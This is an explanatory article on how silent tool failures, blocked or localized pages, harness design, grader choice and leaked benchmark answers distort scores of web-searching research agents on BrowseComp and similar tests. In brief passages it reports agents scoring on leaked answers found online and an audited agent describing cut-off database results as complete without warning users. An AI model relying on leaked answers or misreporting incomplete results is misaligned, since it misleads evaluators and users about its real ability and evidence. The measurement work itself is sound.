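# How search and tool failures distort evaluations of deep-research agents

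## What does a deep-research agent's test score measure?

A deep-research agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web, reading pages and reasoning over what it finds. In the simplest form of this loop, which Chen, Faria and colleagues describe in *DR Tulu 2*, the agent sends queries to a retriever (the method that selects the documents each query returns) and reads the results until it reaches an answer. One question can take hundreds of searches. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage the agent answers correctly.

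That percentage depends on more than the model, although people tend to read it as a measure of how well the model reasons or does research. A program around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, prompt, limits and answer format. A search company ranks the links, the operators of thousands of websites choose which visitors to serve, and in most cases a second language model marks the answer.

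### One question, from query to grade

Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation for a public version of one such benchmark, gives an example question (not one from the real test). It asks for a 1995 film whose star also played a character named Victoria and, two years after the 1998 World Cup, married the man who scored the winning side's last goal. The answer is *La nouvelle tribu*. A person would first find that Emmanuel Petit scored France's last goal in the final, then that he married the actress Agathe de La Fontaine in 2000, and then look for the 1995 film in a list of her films. An agent does much the same, with a search or two for each step.

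The model first writes a query, which the harness passes to the search tool. The search service may refuse the call even when the model's reasoning is sound. Chen and colleagues say that rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send) and outright failures hinder training agents with live search. Even if only one call in a hundred fails at random, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure. It can usually try again if the tool reports the failure and the harness allows enough turns.

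Next the search tool returns ranked links, each with a snippet, the short text an agent sees before opening the page. The results depend on which search service the tool uses. According to Inspect's *Standard Tools*, the manual for the testing software underneath Inspect Evals, a model with a built-in search service uses it by preference, while other models need an outside one such as Tavily, Exa or Google. Two models in the same comparison may therefore be using different search engines. Inspect's Exa option calls a service in which another language model writes an answer, so one agent may receive a finished conclusion while another receives a list of links. With the Google option, a model first judges which results are relevant, and by default that model is the one under test.

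The model then chooses a page, but only from those the search tool listed. If the snippet breaks off before the sentence about Petit's marriage, a sensible reader might well skip the right page. Some pages are missing on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes a blocklist for BrowseComp, to keep the agent away from places where the answers have leaked. That is a reasonable precaution, though too broad a blocklist would also remove legitimate evidence.

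The fetch tool downloads the chosen page and passes its text to the model. The site may block visitors that look automated, or serve a different page to visitors from another country. In a silent failure, the tool reports success but doesn't deliver the requested content. For example, the model gets a cookie notice instead of the list of films.

After gathering evidence, the model must put its answer where the harness looks for it. In earlier runs of DRACO, a benchmark of long research reports from the search company Perplexity, Anthropic's harness looked for the report between two tags. At high reasoning effort, the models occasionally left out the tags, and the harness scored complete reports as empty. Anthropic now has the model write its report to a file, and control runs showed that this recovers the lost points without otherwise affecting scores.

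The last step is grading. In BrowseComp, a language model compares the agent's answer with the reference answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". In the Inspect Evals version, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another grader. A long report leaves much more room for dispute than a short answer such as a film title. According to Anthropic, the original DRACO paper shows that changing the judge can move absolute scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking.

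So an incorrect answer to the film question may mean that the model confused two footballers or that a website refused a connection. A correct answer is no easier to interpret, because the model may have worked through the chain or may already have known the film.

### The benchmarks, and where scores stand

Four benchmarks recur in the research on these problems. BrowseComp, from Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (April 2025), has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find and easy to check. Wei and colleagues encrypt the questions and answers so that a stray copy does not put them in plain text on the web. GAIA, from Mialon and colleagues (2023), tests general assistants on questions that combine web search with reading files and images and doing calculations. SealQA, from Pham and colleagues (2025), collects factual questions for which web search tends to return conflicting or unhelpful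 results. WebVoyager, from He and colleagues (2024), tests whether an agent can carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding a product or a flight.

BrowseComp scores have risen fast. In the original 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 9.9% without browsing. By October 2026, the top scores on Steel.dev's public leaderboard were above 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a configuration that runs four agents in parallel, was first with 92.2%. The best single agent was GPT-6 Astra with 91.5%, a score taken from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed with 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 90.8%.

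Anthropic reports a higher score, 93.6%, for a team of ten copies of Opus 5, which is 3.1 points above the best single copy in the same experiment. But it ran that experiment on a pre-release configuration and describes the results as a guide to relative rather than absolute performance. Whether the record is 93.6% or 92.2% depends on what counts as the system.

The order at the top doesn't carry much information in any case. If the 1,266 questions are a random sample of possible questions, a score of 91% has a margin of about 1.6 points either way from sampling alone, and the first five entries on the leaderboard lie within 1.8 points of one another. The differences that one model shows between set-ups are often larger. Steel.dev records several such pairs:

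| Model | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | One agent, then several |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | One agent, then several |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | One agent, then several |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% | 78.6% | How the harness trims old text |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | 91.2% | Whether the harness condenses old text |

When a long search overflows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness has to discard or condense something. In the Qwen row, the same model's scores differ by 9.6 points between two ways of doing this. The harness also affects scores outside web search. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% with a different one, the news site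 EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

### Scores from repeated attempts

The same agent can get a question right on one run and wrong on another, because language models sample their output and the live web changes. Testers therefore often run each question several times and summarize the results in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a benchmark has n questions, the agent attempts each one k times, and cᵢ is the number of correct attempts on question i. Then:

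- avg@k = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ / k), the average accuracy of a single attempt, with k runs to steady the estimate.
- pass@k = the share of questions with cᵢ ≥ 1, so one success in k attempts is enough.

Anthropic's 90.8% for Opus 5 on ArXivMath, a test built from recent mathematics papers, is an avg@4, the average over four runs per problem. OpenAI's announcement instead reports the share of SRE-Bench tasks solved in one attempt and the share solved within four. SRE-Bench asks a model to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

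Sol mostly fails the same tasks repeatedly. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would succeed at least once in four attempts on about 96% of tasks, but the actual figure is 68.7%.

Tool faults can produce either a wide or a narrow gap between pass@k and avg@k. Take an agent that would answer every question correctly if its tools worked. If random outages spoil 10% of its attempts, its expected avg@4 is 90%, but its pass@4 is practically 100% because outages very rarely spoil all four attempts at a question. If instead the only useful site for 10% of the questions always blocks the agent, both scores are 90%. A wide gap therefore suggests intermittent failures, but doesn't show whether they come from the search service or the model. A narrow gap doesn't rule out tool faults, since a permanent block affects the scores in the same way as a question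 that is too hard for the agent.

pass@k is also the more exposed of the two to lucky finds. An agent that stumbles on a leaked answer in one run out of four gets full credit for the question under pass@4 and a quarter of it under avg@4.

### Errors in two directions

A confound is a factor other than the ability under test that changes the score. The confounds in the chain above can lower or raise the score. Broken or blocked tools lower it by making the agent fail questions it could have answered. The score rises when the agent remembers an answer, or finds it posted online with the benchmark's questions, and so passes a question it would otherwise have failed.

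Write A for the share of questions the agent would get right by research alone, with working tools and nothing to remember or copy. Write L for the share lost to tool faults and G for the share gained from memory or leaks. The reported score is then

S = A − L + G

and a single number cannot recover three. Say that an agent could honestly research 70 questions out of 100, that a faulty fetch tool costs it 12 of those, and that it gets 12 others from memory. It scores 70. Nobody would look twice at that result, although 24 of the 100 marks are there for the wrong reason. If an engineer then repairs the fetch tool, the score goes to 82, and it looks as if the model has become much better at research.

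Both errors can occur in the same question. If a site blocks the page about Petit's wife but the model remembers who she is, it may still find the right film, and the score won't show that the page was blocked or that the model relied on memory.

Part of the increase in scores from leaked answers can be measured. When Anthropic improved its method for detecting leaks, it found three more cases in the best single-agent BrowseComp run of Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That correction covers only cases an earlier filter had missed, so it cannot show how much leaks would affect a test with no filter. In the multi-agent run, Anthropic flagged 11 cases, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent that saw a leaked answer might therefore have solved the question anyway. Marking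 all 11 cases wrong, as Anthropic later did with flagged cases in its multi-agent runs of Opus 5, would have lowered the Opus 4.6 score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

Search and tool failures may distort comparisons between models, even though every model faces the same web. Models in one comparison may not share a search engine. A model that makes 200 calls meets more faults than one that makes 20, and a model that remembers more loses less when a page won't load. Rankings can hold when absolute scores shift a great deal, as they did across the DRACO judges, but this seems much less likely when search tools cause the shift.

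### Three claims that one score may have to support

How much a confound matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A researcher may want to say that the model reasons well, or draws the right conclusion from the evidence it has. Someone building an agent may care more about how well it searches, which means writing good queries, picking good pages and noticing when it has been looking in the wrong place. A customer wants to know whether the whole product works today.

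A failed fetch weakens the claim about reasoning because the model never saw the list of films, so its wrong answer is no evidence about what it would have concluded from one. The claim about searching also suffers, although good researchers work around failed sources, and an agent that finds the same film list on another site has shown that skill. But a failed fetch tests the skill only if another site has the same facts and the agent can tell that the fetch failed.

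If the score is meant to describe the product, it should count search and tool failures, because an agent that cannot open a page is a worse product for the customer, whoever is to blame. A correct answer from memory spoils a test of searching, but it may satisfy a customer, as long as the fact hasn't changed since training. Leaked benchmark answers raise the score without helping customers, whose questions have no published answer key.

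Published scores mostly don't show how well the product will work for a customer, even though they reflect how the tools behaved during the test. OpenAI notes that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, where the system prompt and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT, and that each score is the highest it got at any effort setting. A customer who has the default settings and a different search tool and network connection is using a different system from the one that scored 91.5%.

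## How do search and page-reading tools fail without anyone noticing?

The share of a score lost to tool faults should be easy to measure when the software reports its errors, as it normally does. When a program requests a web page, the server replies with a three-digit status code. A 200 means success, 404 means the page doesn't exist, 403 means the server won't allow access, 429 means too many requests, and codes from 500 up mean something broke on the server. If no reply arrives in time, the program records a timeout. All of these except the 200 are explicit failures, which a tester can count afterwards. An agent that sees one can try again or look elsewhere.

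A silent failure comes with HTTP status 200, which means success, so counting error codes misses it. Many silent failures start as explicit errors. Several programs sit between a website and the model, and each reports its own status. When the website refuses a request, one of these programs can pass the refusal to the agent in a reply marked as successful.

### Failed calls that return a success code

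According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the manual for the search service built into Claude, a search that hits a rate limit still returns the success status, 200. The error is a short code in the body of the reply, such as "too_many_requests" or "unavailable", so a harness that checks only the status will record a success. Failed searches also count against any cap the developer sets on searches per turn, so repeated errors can use up an agent's searches before it has found anything.

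A search that runs normally and matches nothing correctly returns an empty list with no error code, but an empty list can also mean that the service didn't recognize part of the query. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another), includes a service that accepts "full_time" and "part_time" as job types but returns zero rows, with a success status (200), for "internship" and "freelance". An agent looking for internships could easily conclude that there are none. Across three services in the study, 19 of 32 requests with altered values failed silently when the rules for valid values appeared only in prose, and none did when the rules were machine-checkable.

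General web search has the opposite problem. It rarely returns no results, because the service ranks whatever is in its index and returns the best matches, however poor. Sethi and colleagues (2026), as summarized in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), found that an explicit error flag stops agents from making up answers when an API tool fails. A search service can't raise such a flag for a page missing from its index, because it can't detect the gap. If the index lacks the page about Emmanuel Petit's marriage, the agent in the earlier film example still gets a full list of links about footballers.

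Sometimes no search takes place. APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, warns customers that its default gateway accepts requests with Claude's search tool and returns status 200, but never runs the search. The model answers from its training data instead. A tester who used that gateway would report a closed-book run (the same questions with all tools removed) as a search test.

Fetch tools add another layer of status codes. According to its *Scrape* manual, the page-reading service Firecrawl reports the status of the request to Firecrawl separately from the status of the page itself. If a website answers with 403, Firecrawl's reply has status 200 and the field "success: true", and the 403 appears only in the metadata.

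Exa adopted a similar design on 22 May 2025. Before then, a failed page produced an HTTP error, according to Exa's *Contents endpoint status changes* (2025). Since then, the request succeeds even if a page fails, and a "statuses" field lists what happened to each page. The change makes sense because one request can cover several pages that fail for different reasons. But an older harness that only catches HTTP errors would have stopped recording failed pages, even though its code hadn't changed. Searches don't return the "statuses" field, according to Exa's *Error codes*, so it covers only page contents.

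Even when a service reports a failure properly, the report may not reach the model. Tavily returns explicit codes for rate limits (429) and exhausted payment plans (432 and 433). When it can't read one of several pages, it lists that page and the reason under "failed_results" in an otherwise successful reply. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, has a wrapper that connects Tavily to the model. The wrapper's source code, in LlamaIndex's *Tavily research*, passes on the pages under "results" but drops the list of failures. An agent that requests three pages and receives two gets no error message about the third, and an agent that requests one unreadable page gets an empty list.

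Two models tested with Inspect may use different search services, so the same kind of outage could appear as an error code for one model and as a missing document for the other.

Models make mistakes when they use tools, and a careless evaluator will count these as tool faults. For BrowseComp, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists 3,504 cases without an error, 434 mismatches between tool and function, 109 wrong tool names and 22 calls that the software could not parse. A better search service would not have prevented the wrong tool names.

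### What a successful page request contains

Careful error reporting doesn't help when a website sends the wrong content with a 200 status code, which signals success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often this happens. Between 19 and 21 October 2026, Zhang requested 10,307 addresses from a single network location. Of these, 7,293 were ordinary pages. This group included 2,498 pages from 1,507 websites of varying popularity and 4,795 pages that served as sources in ExpertQA, a dataset of answers whose claims experts had checked. The other 3,014 were random addresses, two for each of the 1,507 websites, which almost certainly didn't exist.

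Zhang compared two ways of fetching pages. A static client downloads a page's code in a single request, which uses the fewest resources. A rendered client opens the page in a browser and runs its scripts, and the resulting text served as the reference. A language model then sorted every static reply with status 200 into one of seven types. The counts below cover 4,560 replies, including those to requests for random addresses.

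| Type | What the agent receives | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The main content of a page | 3,575 |
| Shell | Menus and a frame, without the content that scripts load later | 354 |
| Error or substitute | A "not found" message, or another page such as the homepage | 341 |
| Challenge | A captcha or a check for automated visitors | 159 |
| Block | A notice that access is denied | 83 |
| Parked | A placeholder or a "domain for sale" page | 27 |
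| Consent wall | Only a cookie or privacy notice | 21 |

The cookie notice that hid the list of films in the earlier example is a consent wall, the rarest type. Zhang counted a reply as unusable if it was any type other than content or if it was a response to a random address. Zhang also counted a content page as unusable if its static text contained less than half of the sentences and figures that the browser showed.

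Of the 7,293 pages the static client requested, 60.2% returned status 200, but automatic labels marked 20.9% of those as lacking the main content. The client therefore got the main content of about 48% of the pages. Another 21.5% of the pages returned an explicit refusal, which may depend on the visitor's location and identity.

An agent on the live web probably does better than 48%. Two thirds of the pages were sources cited in an older dataset, and 11% of the claim-source pairs in that dataset now point to dead addresses, which a search engine is less likely to list.

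The unusable share also varied by type of site. It was 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites, 23.2% for the cited sources, and 9.8% for pages that site owners list specifically for language models to read. The last figure is lower partly because Zhang sampled only listed links from sites with links already recorded as working.

Challenge and block pages made up 8.2% of the successful replies from cited sources, and four hosts (Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) returned 67% of those pages. Three of the four publish scientific work, so these pages could affect a benchmark of scientific questions far more than one about films.

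Some pages arrive with only part of their text. Where both clients received content, the typical static page kept 98.5% of its sentences and figures, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth, and nearly all of these passed as usable. If the missing text includes the table with the answer, the agent can't find the answer on a page that looks complete.

### Why the reviewed estimate is lower

The 20.9% figure depends on a language model's labels, so Zhang had a different model, Claude, review 300 replies under written rules without seeing those labels. All 300 came from the test split, which contains about a fifth of the sites and is reserved for testing detectors. The automatic labels put the unusable share of that split at 25.5%, and the review lowered it to 20.0%. The automatic labeller caught nearly everything unusable but also flagged many usable pages, and among ordinary pages about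 a third of its flags were wrong.

The reviewed figure of 20.0% covers only the test split, while the automatic figure of 20.9% covers all pages, so the first doesn't confirm the second. By the automatic labels, the unusable share was higher in the test split, which happened to include a few large sites whose pages were mostly unusable, such as MDPI (35 of 36 pages). If the automatic labels overstate the unusable share by the same proportion everywhere, the figure for all pages would be nearer 16%. The reviewed figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3% to 27.7%.

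Zhang labelled only 60 of the pages by hand and agreed with Claude's verdict on 47 of the 57 that were clear enough to judge. Discussion then settled all ten disagreements in Claude's favour, but this is less reassuring because Claude took part in the discussion. About one successful reply in five or six seems a reasonable estimate for a static client at that location in that week.

### Catching a bad page

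Simple checks that require no understanding of the page catch most of these failures. Zhang's best combination flags a reply if any of the following is true:

- The visible text is shorter than 930 characters. Captchas, block notices and empty shells are usually short.
- The request was for a page deep in the site, but the reply is the homepage. Some sites redirect visitors there when a page no longer exists.
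- The text resembles what the same site returns for a random address. If a site answers nonsense with the same page, that page probably isn't the one the agent wanted. Of the sites that answered the random-address test, 13.1% returned a 200.

Together these rules caught 86% of the unusable replies in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the usable ones. The 86% slightly overstates their performance because 31 of the 99 unusable replies were answers to random addresses, which the third rule catches almost by design. On ordinary pages the rules together caught 79% of unusable replies, mostly through text length. The comparison with a random address, used alone, caught 7%. Most of the misses were shells with enough menu or licence text to pass the length rule.

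Detectors that read the text didn't clearly beat these rules. A trained text classifier caught 91% of unusable replies but wrongly flagged 13.3% of usable ones. Qwen3-32B, a language model that Zhang prompted to classify each reply, caught only 57% and labelled most of the shells as content. That model is small and old by late 2026, and its reasoning mode was off, so a current agent may do better. But it was told to look for bad pages, while an agent in the middle of a research task may not be told to check whether a page of menus is missing its content.

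Opening every page in a browser is a slow and incomplete remedy. The median fetch took 19.7 seconds in the browser and 1.6 seconds without it. The browser also failed to get the content of 6.5% of the pages that the static client read successfully, sometimes because the site blocked it.

Opening only the flagged pages in a browser worked about as well as opening every page, and was faster. In a simulation on the test split, it produced usable content for 81.4% of pages at 5.8 seconds per page, compared with 80.3% at 20.6 seconds per page when every page was opened.

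Some fetch tools have no browser to fall back on. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the February 2026 version of Claude's page reader doesn't support pages that scripts build. It also cuts off pages longer than a limit the developer sets, and it may return an outdated saved copy. If an agent using such a tool gets only the shell of a script-built page, requesting the page again won't retrieve the missing content.

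### When the grader can't read the page either

Some evaluations check an agent's citations by fetching the cited pages again, and the grader's fetch tool can fail in the same ways as the agent's. Zhang tested this on 6,156 claim-source pairs from ExpertQA. Each source's saved text from 2023 supported its claim, and a language model judged whether the page still did. A source has drifted if it no longer supports its claim.

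Counting every HTTP 200 response as the real page made 21.9% of the sources appear to have drifted. Simple detection rules alone lowered the figure to 10.2%, and it fell to 5.8% after Zhang set aside the unusable replies. Of the 274 apparent drifts, 217 were error pages, placeholders, bot checks, block notices, page shells or incomplete pages. When the tool returned a captcha, for example, the judge correctly reported that the evidence was missing, but that didn't show that the source had drifted. The judge's errors may account for some of the gap between 21.9% and 5.8%, because the judge saw a different set of pages under each counting method.

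The error may even change how systems rank. Two of the systems in ExpertQA took their sources from Sphere, a saved corpus of web pages. By status codes alone, the system that retrieved sources before writing looked slightly worse than the one that looked for them afterwards, with 33.3% drift against 30.1%. With the unusable pages removed, it looked better, with 6.2% against 10.3%. Those last two percentages are based on few drifts, so the new order is uncertain too. But a grader that relies on status codes will mark agents down for citing publishers that block the grader.

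### How page failures add up

One bad page in five sounds tolerable until a question needs several pages. Suppose that an answer depends on four pages, and that each is readable with probability 0.8. If the failures are independent,

P(all four readable) = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

so the agent gets all of its evidence on only about 41% of such questions. The chance is 64% for two pages and 17% for eight. A tester who plotted scores against the number of pages required would see a steady decline, and might well put it down to weak reasoning over long chains.

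Real blocks are not independent. If all four pages belong to one publisher that blocks the agent from either all of them or none, the chance of reading all four is 80%. The agent may also find the same fact on another page. If each of the four facts appears on two pages that fail independently, the chance of finding all four facts is (1 − 0.2²)⁴, or about 85%. BrowseComp questions probably have fewer alternative pages than most, because they rely on facts chosen for being hard to find.

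### Failures in other kinds of agent

Other kinds of agent have similar problems. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audits an agent that queries biology databases through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects language models to scientific tools. Its definition of silent failure is not limited to bad pages. It covers any case where a call appears to succeed, the information is incomplete or otherwise unfit for the task, and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate warning. In the paper's example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent describes them as "the records".

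Tests of 15 databases, using 198 cases, found 91 confirmed failures, including 52 in the databases' APIs and 25 in the wrappers. For example, the API for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, supplies a field showing which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification, but a wrapper drops it before the agent can see it. LlamaIndex's wrapper similarly drops Tavily's list of failed pages.

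The 91 failures are 46% of the test cases, a far higher share than in ordinary use, because a language model first searched the documentation for likely faults and then wrote queries to trigger them. The audit is better evidence of where faults arise than of how often they do, and few of the confirmed ones came from the agent misreading a complete result. Singh and colleagues also observed, without counting cases, that the agent generally mentioned obvious failures, such as an unavailable API, but often didn't mention silent ones, such as cut-off results.

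Visible failures can also hurt an agent's performance. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested browser agents, which click through websites to complete tasks. A program between the agent and the website deliberately inserted either a network error (a ten-second delay and an error page) or a server error (code 500). In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The agents in the main experiment all used GPT-4o, so the absolute scores are dated. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

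| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with advice to refresh | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (simulated sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| REAL (copies of popular sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% |

On WebVoyager, advising GPT-4o to refresh restored almost all the performance it had lost to network errors. The model could handle the errors but mostly didn't try until the prompt included this advice, so it's hard to say whether the 2% was due to a broken connection, a weak model or a poor prompt. The same advice didn't help on REAL.

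The length of a run doesn't reliably show whether a tool failed. With network errors, agents on WebArena took about 3 steps per task instead of 13, apparently because they gave up early, but agents on WebVoyager took 24 instead of 17.

Kara and colleagues inserted the faults themselves, so their results show how sensitive these agents were to faults but not how much real outages lower scores. The agents also received explicit errors, whereas a research agent that receives a captcha with status 200 has to work out for itself that something went wrong.

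### A missing tool that looked like a weak model

A fetch tool can also work as designed and still be unable to read a class of documents. FutureSearch (2025), which runs the Deep Research Bench benchmark, compared 11 commercial research products. ChatGPT with o3 and web search came first by a comfortable margin, and Claude's two web products ranked in the middle. FutureSearch was slightly surprised by Claude's results, then realized that, as of 6 May 2025, both Claude products seemed unable to read PDFs, an ability that some tasks required or at least rewarded.

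Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 performed about the same when FutureSearch ran both in its own simple agent, with the same tools for searching and reading documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did noticeably better in that agent than in Anthropic's own products. The product scores alone would have made it look like a much weaker researcher than o3.

FutureSearch calls PDFs only a likely cause of that gap, and how much they contributed is uncertain. The products had different prompts and search tools, ran on a smaller set of 66 tasks, and used the live web, while FutureSearch's own agents worked from stored pages. People noticed the problem only because they expected more of Claude, and the missing PDF reader might never have been found if a model with a weaker reputation had got the same score.

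## How do the location and identity of the test machine change what an agent can read?

A fetch tool can only read what a website sends it, and many websites send different pages to different visitors. An agent running in Virginia may answer a question that the same agent fails in Frankfurt, because the newspaper with the answer blocks European visitors. A test's vantage point is the network location it runs from. Websites also react to the visitor's identity, meaning the program that makes the request and the name it gives.

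The relevant location is that of the machine requesting the page, which may not be the tester's computer. A hosted fetch tool sends requests from the tool company's servers, so a tester in London may be reading the web as it appears in Ohio. If two models in the same comparison each use their own developer's fetch tool, they may also be reading the web from different countries.

### What the agent receives

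Geo-blocking means refusing or replacing a page because of the country the request comes from. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) lists copyright, economic sanctions, privacy law, fraud and the cost of serving distant visitors among the reasons. Some sites say that they are blocking the visitor, which gives an agent something to act on. In 2018, the American retailer JCPenney told visitors from London, "We are currently unable to provide a shopping experience for this country." But *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) reports other sites that returned an unexplained 403, dropped the connection or let the request time out, and a few that sent a block page with status 200. An agent that gets a timeout can't tell whether the site is blocking its country or is down.

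Localization means showing different content at the same address depending on the visitor's country. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the WebVoyager benchmark, gives several examples: ESPN may hide ice hockey from its homepage in some countries, Amazon changes the language, and sites may have to show visitors in the EU a cookie banner. Time zones matter too, because the benchmark includes tasks such as finding a locksmith in Texas City that is open now.

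A localized page is the hardest of these to notice because the request succeeds and the page is complete, so the simple checks that caught most bad pages in Zhang's study would usually pass it. An agent that correctly reads a price in euros may still be marked wrong if the answer key gives the price in dollars.

Bot-blocking means refusing or replacing a page because the visitor looks automated. A site, or a security company it hires, can judge this from the visitor's network address, browser traits, or the name in its request (the User-Agent string). The agent may receive a refusal, a captcha or a "checking your browser" page.

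A tester can rarely tell from one refusal why a site refused. If an agent in a German data centre gets a 403 error, the site may be blocking requests from Germany, requests from data centres or that particular program. To find out which, the tester has to repeat the request and change one of these at a time.

### How common are country blocks?

In May 2018, Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues requested 7,081 addresses from 16 vantage points in nine countries, mostly three times each. They looked for sites that always loaded in the United States but never in Pakistan, or never in the three African countries they tested. To rule out bad connections, they kept only sites that failed in the same way throughout a region. They then tried the remaining sites by hand and traced how far the requests travelled through the network, which helps distinguish blocking by the website from government censorship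 along the route.

The study found 42 sites unavailable in Pakistan and 19 in Africa, and confirmed that the website's own server was responsible in 14 of the Pakistani cases and 13 of the African ones. These are well under 1% of the addresses, but the method was designed to miss some cases rather than wrongly accuse a site. A plain count of refusals shows a bigger difference. A home connection in Lahore received a 403 error from 113 addresses, compared with about 60 for one in Berkeley, though not all of that difference is due to geography.

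The United States doesn't have access to everything either. Two recruitment sites for Pakistan's armed forces loaded only in Pakistan.

A change in the law can also suddenly make pages unavailable in one region. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law with heavy fines, took effect on 25 May 2018. Afroz, Javed and colleagues requested the same 7,081 addresses from London, Sofia and Frankfurt before and after that date. The same 74 sites stopped loading normally in all three cities. Of these, 47 gave a legal reason, and all 47 were local news sites, including the newspapers of Omaha and Richmond. Local newspapers are a likely source of the kind of obscure fact that BrowseComp asks about, though most questions don't depend on these sites.

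The same study counted country blocks on sites that use Cloudflare, which delivers and protects pages for many websites. Cloudflare's error pages state when a site owner has banned a country, so the reason for these blocks does not have to be inferred. Of 85,421 sites that used Cloudflare, 524 (about 0.6%) showed such a page to at least one of five vantage points. Ukraine received 257 of these pages, Scotland 161 and the United States 21, although the American run covered fewer sites.

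These counts are eight years old, and sites may have added or lifted blocks since. They suggest that explicit country blocks affected few sites but were concentrated among certain kinds, such as local news and national retailers. The effect of geo-blocking on a benchmark could therefore range from almost nothing to the loss of a whole category of questions.

### How often do sites refuse automated browsers?

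Bot-blocking affects many more sites. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) opened the homepages of 10,000 popular sites from one data centre in Nuremberg between 27 February and 2 March 2026. They visited each site with Firefox and with Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Each browser ran once with a normal display and once "headless", without a visible window, as programs on servers often do.

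A site counted as soft-blocked if it returned status 403, 429 or 503. More than 2,000 sites per configuration failed for unrelated reasons, such as connection errors, so the last column below excludes them from the soft-blocked share.

| Browser | Loaded | Soft-blocked | Soft-blocked, of those that loaded or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 55.5% | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chromium, with display | 64.4% | 7.2% | 10.1% |
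| Firefox, headless | 64.6% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, with display | 64.6% | 6.8% | 9.5% |

Headless Chromium did worst mainly because it identifies itself in its request headers. Those headers explained about three quarters of the cases where a site refused only this configuration. Firefox lost access to almost no sites by running headless. So two harnesses running the same model in the same data centre could differ in access to about 8% of popular sites just because they use different browsers.

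A site can return a 403 for reasons other than bot detection. Of the 1,554 sites that refused at least one configuration, 59% returned a page with signs of a known anti-bot service. Another 23% refused some configurations but not others, which a broken server or a country block wouldn't normally do. Gundelach and colleagues attribute both groups, 82% in total, to bot detection. The remaining 282 sites refused every configuration they responded to. The cause could be a country block, a block on the data centre's network or a misconfigured server, and testing from one vantage point isn't enough to distinguish between them.

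Refusals depended much more on which company delivered the page than on how popular the site was. On Cloudflare's network, 37% of sites refused at least one configuration, compared with 26% on Akamai's. An agent that looks for a second source after a refusal may well be refused again if both sites use the same protection service.

The range of 7% to 15% probably understates how often a research agent is blocked. It leaves out block pages with status 200, and it covers only homepages, which seldom contain the evidence an agent needs. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) ran several crawlers on 2,000 popular sites and found that sites refused standard automated browsers more often after the first page.

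Even web measurement researchers rarely report whether sites blocked their browsers. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies from 2020 to 2025 that used automated browsers, and 83% didn't mention blocking.

### When a site refuses the agent's name

Many AI companies' fetch tools identify themselves honestly. ChatGPT's page reader, for example, uses the name ChatGPT-User. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often sites refuse requests because of the name they carry. In October 2026, they requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser and under a range of other names, using the same software and network. They made three Chrome requests around the others and counted a refusal of another name only when all three Chrome requests succeeded. This excluded sites that refused every request from that location, so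 the figures reflect the effect of the name rather than geo-blocking.

The test ran from a campus network, a home connection in the same country and a data centre in Australia. The table shows the share of sites that refused requests made under each name.

| Declared name | Campus | Home connection | Australian data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
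| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| GPTBot (collects training data) | 26.2% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% | 22.7% | 13.9% |
| A common Python download tool | 23.1% | 17.6% | 13.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

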